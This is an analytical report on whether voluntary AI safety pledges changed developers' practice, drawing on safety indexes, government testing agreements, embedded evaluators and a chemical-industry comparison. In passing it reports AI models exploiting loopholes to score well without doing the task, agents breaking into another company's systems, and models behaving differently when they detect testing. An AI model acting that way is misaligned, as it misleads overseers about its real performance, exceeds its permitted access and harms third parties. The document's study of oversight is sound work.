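The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index graded six companies. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu received a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The next table compares the December 2025 scores, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with those of July 2026.

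| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | |

The three leaders improved after the first edition and then levelled off. Seven of the eight companies in both recent editions scored lower in the later one, and the average for all eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding of the July edition, that large developers had weakened some of their safety commitments.

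Changes as small as the leaders' could come from one or two reviewers. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which moved it from a C+ to a C in the Institute's table, although the report's text still gives it a C+. Six of the eight reviewers from December 2025 stayed on the panel, and one new reviewer joined. Of the 37 indicators, 35 carried over, and the two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, fall under current harms.

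A steady overall score can also hide changes in individual domains. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a B for risk assessment, which fell to a C+ by July 2026. Over the same period, its grades for frameworks, governance, current harms and existential safety each rose by a notch, roughly offsetting the drop.

The larger changes lower down partly reflect who answered the Institute's survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and its grade rose from D- to D+. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the answers give reviewers evidence for other domains. The companies' practices may also have changed. Reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modelling in its newer framework and criticised xAI for publishing no data on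 whether its models could automate AI research.

All three Chinese companies dropped to an F in risk assessment, Z.ai from a D+ and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from a D. The Institute says it grades against absolute standards, so in principle the lower grades mean that these companies documented less testing for their newer models than for their older ones. But reviewers may also have come to expect more as models became more capable, in which case a company could test as it did before and still receive a lower grade.

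These grades cannot be compared with a score from before either main pledge, because the first edition appeared sixteen months after the White House signing and six months after the Seoul summit. Any improvement in practice that the pledges caused at signing would already be included in the first grades.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the first *Foundation Model Transparency Index* in October 2023. It scored ten companies on 100 indicators of what they disclosed about a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products build on. The companies could respond to their scores before publication. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. Only some indicators concern testing and its results, so the index is mainly relevant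 to the White House promise to report publicly on models' capabilities and limits.

*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives average transparency scores of 37 out of 100 for 2023, 58 for 2024 and 40 for 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the exact 2025 average as 40.69.

One could read these numbers as an effect of the pledges. On that reading, companies promised public reporting in July 2023, their scores rose by 21 points by May 2024, and then they lost interest. The first edition is even close to a baseline, since it appeared only three months after the first signing and companies had probably published much of what it covered before they signed.

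The fall after 2024 is the weakest part of that story. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them after release. It also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. New companies can lower the average even if no company discloses less than before. If ten of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition had kept an average of 58 and three newcomers had each scored 14, as xAI did, the new average would be (10 × 58 + 3 × 14) / 13, or about 48. That would account for more than half of the drop, and harder indicators could account for some of the rest. *Exame* itself advises caution because of the change in criteria.

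The index itself may also explain the rise between 2023 and 2024. Its researchers contact companies, show them their scores and discuss the scores before publication. For the 2025 edition, they approached 23 companies. Seven prepared their own transparency reports, and the researchers wrote reports on six more. A company that learns which 100 facts the researchers look for can publish some of them with little effort, and its score will rise even if a pledge to the White House had no influence.

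Signers of the Seoul pledge appear at both ends of the 2025 ranking. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. Yet xAI had published a safety framework by then and IBM had not. A company can evidently be open about how it builds a model without having a policy on when to stop building one, and vice versa, so a score for one does not measure the other.

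### SaferAI's ratings

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its public ranking of companies' safety frameworks in July 2026. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in the frameworks domain of its own scorecard and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, but its panel assigns the grades. The two scorecards are therefore not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate assessments would be.

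The scorecards still disagree in places. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework just above Google DeepMind's in 2025. That December, the Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ on frameworks and Meta a D+. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in September 2025, so the two sets of scorers may have read different texts. The panel's grades may also reflect a company's general reputation, which SaferAI's detailed criteria leave less room for.

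SaferAI's method has an advantage over both indexes because researchers could apply it to past versions of frameworks, which are dated and still available. They could use the same criteria to score versions from April 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and later ones. Companies with no framework in April 2024 would start at zero. Comparing signers' gains with non-signers' would then show how much the pledge improved the documents, but not whether anyone followed them.

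### Signers and non-signers in the July 2026 scores

The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul pledge and those that did not. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai as signers, which agrees with the names the British government announced in May 2024. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign.

The seven signers average 1.45, about twice the two non-signers' 0.67, but the comparison changes when the signers that already had a safety framework are counted separately.

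| Group | Companies | Average, July 2026 | Average, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Signed, no earlier framework | Meta, Z.ai, xAI, Mistral | 0.80 | 1.13 (without Mistral) |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The three early adopters are 1.52 points ahead of the other signers, who are only 0.13 points ahead of non-signers. Almost all of the apparent advantage of signing comes from companies that had adopted the Seoul pledge's central practice before signing.

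Even the remaining 0.13 may not reflect any difference in how the companies treat risk. One information-sharing indicator records whether a company signed the Seoul pledge. If reviewers weighted the indicators in that domain equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 4 × 1/60, or about 0.07, to the overall score. The Institute reports that companies without a framework also got credit in the frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

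Nine companies are also too few for a reliable average. Google DeepMind's first framework may have followed the Seoul summit. Counting the company as a later adopter raises the average for signers without an earlier framework from 0.80 to 1.04 and nearly triples their lead over non-signers.

Both non-signers are Chinese, which further complicates the comparison. Z.ai, the only Chinese signer in the index, scored 0.88 against Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. The Institute attributes both ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral, which signed both the Seoul pledge and the European Code of Practice, came last.

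The change between the two editions is no more informative. The three later adopters that appear in both editions lost 0.18 points on average, while the non-signers lost 0.33. This gap is weak evidence that signing slowed the decline, because only Meta improved. The other two signers lost 0.38 on average.

The gap is much wider between companies that signed the White House pledge and those that didn't. The four that signed, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, average 2.07, while the other five average 0.64. But the four were already red-teaming their models when they signed, and they have kept their lead.

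The Institute also records how far companies have carried out their Seoul frameworks. Anthropic reported in its survey answers that most of its policy was fully in operation, and the Institute lists Meta's framework the same way. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. A company can be further along with a lower-graded framework, since a modest framework is easier to finish than an ambitious one. Reviewers gave Meta a C- on frameworks and OpenAI a C+.

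### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have used much better data to study voluntary promises in other industries. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, particularly after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the worst company's accidents hurt them all.

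Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution continually but let each company set its own targets, much as the Seoul pledge lets each developer set its own thresholds. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to carry out the codes.

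King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cut pollution faster than non-members. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants had to report their emissions of listed chemicals from 1987, two years before the programme began. The study covers 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Membership among these firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

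To compare very different plants, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the legal threshold for reporting an accidental spill. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and took the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions.

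They first examined which firms had joined. Firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, had well-known names, concentrated on chemicals, or polluted more than others of their size and type. These firms had the most to gain from a good collective reputation, and perhaps from the cover that membership gave them.

King and Lenox then found that from 1990 to 1996, members improved their emissions relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members, a statistically significant difference. A second test compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between members and non-members. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test had few changes in membership to draw on.

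The comparison with the years before 1990 is the most useful for judging a pledge. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than two. In the terms used for AI pledges, non-members are the baseline, and the programme's added effect on its members' yearly rate of reduction was about minus nine percentage points.

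Without data on the non-members, an observer would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The association could have pointed to that drop after its members made their promise, just as AI companies can now point to red teams and system cards.

The result has other possible explanations. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to companies outside the programme, which then cleaned up faster. If so, the non-members' progress was partly an effect of the programme and makes a poor baseline. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study measures only emissions, so it would miss any improvement in worker safety or emergency planning.

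Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. Their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They criticised King and Lenox for relying on a measure of yearly output that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Because companies choose whether to join, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and the whole company may join. Its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant even though it faces no local pressure to pollute less. If Responsible Care works, emissions at the Louisiana plant should fall faster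 than at similar plants whose owners stayed out.

On average, plants in Responsible Care cut their pollution per employee no more than comparable non-member plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members', which would cancel about one year of the industry's usual progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same firm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically. They advised against relying on programmes that lack outside certification and penalties, as Responsible Care did before 2002.

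### A comparable study of AI companies

An AI version of this research would need a measure of practice that covers both signers and non-signers and starts well before July 2023. No law required developers to report their safety testing in 2022, so researchers would have to rebuild the record from dated documents. They could record whether the developer of each major model released since 2022 published dangerous capability evaluations, whether outsiders tested the model before release, and how long the testing lasted. Comparing models instead of companies gives more observations, although models from the same company are not independent.

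Companies joined both pledges in several rounds, so the signing dates would help show whether a pledge changes practice. If it does, the change should follow each company's signing date and not appear at all companies at once.

Selection would probably make the pledges look more effective than they are, because AI developers with an established testing record signed first. In the chemical industry, by contrast, the dirtier firms joined, which makes a programme look worse than it is if those firms also find it harder to improve. A researcher would therefore want to study companies that signed for reasons unrelated to their safety work, as Dow's Louisiana plant joined because of New Jersey. Naver and Samsung come closest, because their government co-hosted the Seoul summit, but two companies are too few for a statistical test.

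Researchers would also have to choose an outcome measure equivalent to emissions. The scorecards mostly grade procedures and documents, which are closer to Responsible Care's codes of practice than to pollution. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one possible measure, the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the safety start-up Gray Swan, which runs 17 benchmarks on the models. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although both companies are near the top of the AI Safety Index. The tracker is new, so it has no past results to compare with the dates of the pledges, but researchers could run its benchmarks on older models that are still available.

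## Records of access given to government testers

The scorecards contain no data from before the pledges. No state institute for testing frontier models existed before November 2023, so any test by such an institute is new as government testing. But outside testing had already begun, since ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023. If a company gives a government office the access it would otherwise have given a non-profit, the pledge changes who does the testing but adds little to the amount.

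Governments also built their testing institutes while they were collecting the pledges. A company might have given a competent institute access to its models just because the institute asked, so an effect of the institutes could be mistaken for an effect of the pledges.

### The Bletchley statement

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit and published a statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (2023), on 2 November. The parties to the statement were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

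The published statement does not contain the promise of testing before release that Computer Weekly attributed to four major developers. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and shared an ambition to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company committed to hand over a particular model, do so by a certain date, or wait for the results. The four developers may have promised more in conversation, but outsiders cannot hold them to that.

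In the statement, governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after release, and in tests that cover national security and harm to society. A government could fulfil this role by making sure that a company had brought in outside evaluators, without testing anything itself. Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own safety tests. In its press release, the UK government (2023) called the outcome a "ground-breaking plan" and presented it as a shift in responsibility for testing.

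The role also covers only models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers are American, so under this wording the United States would see that GPT or Claude was tested, and Britain, as a country where people would use the models, could expect to hear the results. Governments planned to share results where they could do so safely. However, the British institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024, so the host government was preparing to test models to which the statement gave it no claim.

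Journalists reported in spring 2024 that the British institute still lacked pre-release access to leading models. The companies were late under the promise that Computer Weekly described but had not breached the published statement, so a compliance score for Bletchley would depend on which version the scorer used.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal standards agency that houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

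This was a clearer promise than the Bletchley statement because it named the recipient and covered each company's major new models. It was still voluntary, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period and does not explain what would happen if the testers found something alarming. A company could give the testers a model a few days before launch and still meet the announced terms.

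NIST presented the agreements as building on the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration. That is some evidence that the July 2023 pledge helped bring about the agreements, though an agency has an interest in linking its work to the president's. Sixteen companies had signed the White House pledge by then, but only two signed memoranda, so the pledge did not automatically lead to an agreement.

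Twenty months later, on 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the next agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all parties to the Bletchley statement. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

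The testing agreements survived a change of administration, which matters for the baseline. The companies could have let them lapse after Trump overrode Biden's executive order on AI, but they renegotiated the agreements, and three more companies joined. They valued either the testing or good relations with the government that asked for it. The 2023 pledge does not explain much in either case, since officials had by then rewritten the terms around their own priorities.

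On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised another voluntary arrangement, a framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the text was still unpublished. People outside the process therefore cannot use the framework to check a company's conduct.

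### What the testers received and published

By late 2024, at least two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were giving government testers access to models before release, according to their answers to Miller. The British and American institutes published their first joint reports around the same time, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale, so only the companies, not their customers, could use the findings before launch.

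By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first memoranda. NIST's total combines pre-release tests, post-release tests and other research, so it does not show how often the government saw a model in time to influence its launch. Some of the evaluations covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased when NIST announced the figure.

The testers also had more than an ordinary customer's access. According to NIST, developers "frequently" gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, a wording that leaves the choice with the developer. A tester who gets only refusals to questions about a pathogen learns about the safeguards, but the model may still be able to answer if an attacker gets around them. Testing the model without safeguards therefore gives a better estimate of the danger if they fail.

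It is much harder to find out whether this access changed any release. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but did not identify an improvement, a delay or a cancelled launch in its announcement. Some changes may have been too sensitive to describe. If a government found that a chatbot could help someone build a weapon, it would not want to publish the details, and the company would presumably fix the problem quietly. The 40 evaluations therefore show that testers had access, but not what resulted from it.

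The American public record has since become thinner. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the centre had hired and fired a director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics worried that this would let politics influence the findings.

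The British institute's annual budget is roughly eight times the centre's $10 million. It continued to publish in 2026, with reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two government testers had access to some of the same companies but produced very different public records. What outsiders learn depends on the tester's money and independence as well as on the company's promise. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the American memoranda, as NIST described them, require a government to publish anything.

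### A new practice or a new tester

The pledges can be read as introducing government testing before release. Before November 2023, no government body checked frontier models for dangerous capabilities before the public could use them, and by 2026 at least five leading developers had agreed to let one do so. The pledges can also be read as extending an existing practice, in which companies that already let outsiders test their models added a government office, on terms the companies could withdraw.

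OpenAI's own accounts support the second reading. In a post on external testing, OpenAI said it had supported independent evaluations of early model versions before deployment since GPT-4, which predates every government institute. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory experiments and hacking. In its answers to the AI Safety Index survey of July 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI treated government and private testers alike. Asked whether it had commissioned outside testing before deployment, it ticked yes and listed the American and British institutes beside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "an additional layer of validation". The testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

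The effect of government tests depends heavily on whether they added to private tests or replaced some of them. Suppose a company would have given two non-profits three weeks each with a new model, or six tester-weeks in total. If it also admits a government institute for three weeks, the total rises to nine. If it drops one non-profit to make room for the institute, the total stays at six, and the only gain is whatever the institute can do that the non-profit could not.

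The dates in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggest that private testing did not shrink. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, lists its tests of GPT-4 and Claude under March 2023 and its next evaluation, of GPT-4o, under 7 August 2024. From then until September 2026 it lists eleven evaluations in partnership with companies, and three more of Chinese models without company involvement. One of the eleven, from January 2025, covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which the two governments had just tested, so in at least that case government testing was additional to private testing.

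METR's list gives a reason to doubt that the July 2023 White House pledge led to outside testing. Seven companies promised such testing that month, but METR's next entry came more than a year later. Entries resumed three weeks before the American memoranda were signed, so the signing did not cause the restart, although the companies could already have been negotiating with the government for some time. The gap does not prove that the pledge had no effect, because METR is only one tester and was still developing its methods during that period. Its dates also do not always show when a test took place or whether the model was already on sale.

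The one advantage government testers have over private ones is access to classified knowledge, which improves what their tests can find. A biologist with a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, while an outside expert may not be free to discuss it. The case that the pledges had an effect beyond developers' existing practice is strongest here, because no non-profit could have supplied this knowledge on the same terms.

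Access to models without safeguards is less distinctive, because METR, a private tester, has had it too. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received a "railfree" version along with the final one, and it could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working toward an answer. But METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) posted about the evaluation. Government testers also depend on the company for access, but the American case suggests that they may need the White House's permission to publish.

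Timing weakened both kinds of test. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a non-governmental evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, argued that such tests miss dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally. Its example was an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before an outsider would have received a final version. Apollo also argued that risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

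OpenAI's statement that it shares early versions is consistent with this, because a tester can have an early copy of a model and still know nothing about how the company uses it or what its monitors catch. The Bletchley statement and the American memoranda define access in terms of a model and its release, so even full compliance would not have given testers this information.

### The White House accord of September 2026

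The incidents of that summer led to promises of deeper access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down while safety measures caught up, and promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Seventeen days later President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

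The accord is one page long. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in *Homeland Security News Wire* by a writer who had negotiated binding agreements for the US committee on foreign investment, examines its wording. The signers "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, and the words "believe" and "should" make this promise impossible to break. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both read the accord as covering independent outside assessment, so it has some substance for at least those two companies.

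Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, judged that the accord's commitments go little further than those the companies had already made. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, found that the accord closely echoed the 2023 pledge, except that it added outside experts inside the development process who could raise the alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised this addition less than three weeks before the accord. The Seoul text had similarly repeated the policies of the three companies that led on safety frameworks.

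In the 2026 accord, the government asked companies to arrange their own auditors, whereas in 2023 and 2024 governments had asked to test models themselves. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also being encouraged to hire evaluators. The companies can limit those evaluators' access or drop them, which is harder to do with a regulator. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger the government had known at the time that voluntary promises would not be enough.

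### What has come of the embedded evaluators

Both companies had signed up evaluators by mid-November. The table sets out the terms as the companies, the evaluators and news reports described them.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | No veto; Anthropic may make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
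| SecureBio at Anthropic | Lowest of three access tiers | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed; a second study of its monitors | Reports to follow |
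| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic came closer to what it had promised. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they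 feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

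ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the work behind that report "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators. For the study, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It had also reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was therefore already moving toward deep outside access before September, and the promise broadened that access and gave METR firmer rights to publish.

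OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They give each evaluator a defined subject and the materials that go with it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose any refusal to confirm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI runs on its models after training to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

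Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for admitting evaluators at all and for its choice of them, but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees, who mostly need prior approval. She argued that staff are the people who tell investigators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

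Both theories of treaty compliance can explain this case. The promise OpenAI made under public pressure on 12 September had shrunk by 16 November, when it had to work inside a company with secrets to protect, and no penalty followed, as Downs and colleagues would predict. But OpenAI delivered something, and it defended the shortfall by citing missing standards and promising more later, which is how Chayes and Chayes expect a party to behave when it feels bound by its word. The pilots whose length is known last between six weeks and four months, so whether they are renewed will be a better test than their launch.

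OpenAI wrote that the pilots "also" support its commitments under the accord, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro read this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, which is more than the sentence states. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, and he took the omission as a sign of retreat. The weaker government pledge may thus have given the company an easier standard to meet than the one it had set for itself.

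OpenAI was under other pressures during the same weeks. Its agents had broken into another company, its closest rival had already admitted METR, and California had filed a lawsuit accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety. It had also worked with Apollo and METR for years. Any of these could have led to the pilots without the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the four signers that had not promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, offer a clearer comparison. If they admit outside auditors on similar terms in the months after signing, the evidence that the accord caused the change will be stronger than it is for Anthropic or OpenAI.

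## Cases in which companies weakened or tightened their practice

Cases in which companies were under pressure, such as from a launch date or a model close to a danger threshold, show whether pledges stopped them from cutting back. There have been several such cases since 2024. In the summer of 2026, two companies also slowed their own work.

### Shorter tests and missing system cards

Outside experts began testing GPT-4 about seven months before OpenAI released it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, ten months after promising the White House that it would red-team its major releases. Transformer relayed a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, finishing them in one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Transformer's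 article includes no reply from OpenAI.

The seven months and the week are not directly comparable, because the seven months cover a whole programme of outside work and the week covers only internal tests. But if the whistleblower is right, the pledge did not protect the time set aside for testing. The White House text sets no minimum length for red-teaming, so a week of tests can satisfy it.

The Decoder mentioned later reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, may explain why. The company was releasing improved models more often and wanted automated evaluations that could keep pace, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check them. A short automated test may find as much as a long manual one, but outsiders can't tell whether it does from its length.

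Some companies appear never to have begun a test they promised. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the White House pledge. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The company's account of Llama 2 had not described a self-replication test either, so Meta's testing on this point had apparently not changed a year after it signed the pledge.

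The White House pledge also asks companies to publish reports on their new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told reporters that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card that July. It never signed the White House pledge, so the relevant commitments are the transparency promises it made at Seoul.

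OpenAI's explanation fits the White House text, which covers only models above a certain level of capability. The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of OpenAI's leaders makes the final decision. A company that decides which of its models count as frontier models also decides which ones need a report.

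### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The April 2025 version replaced the old ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. It allows OpenAI to release a model that reaches High once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

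The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI explained that a reckless competitor would make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

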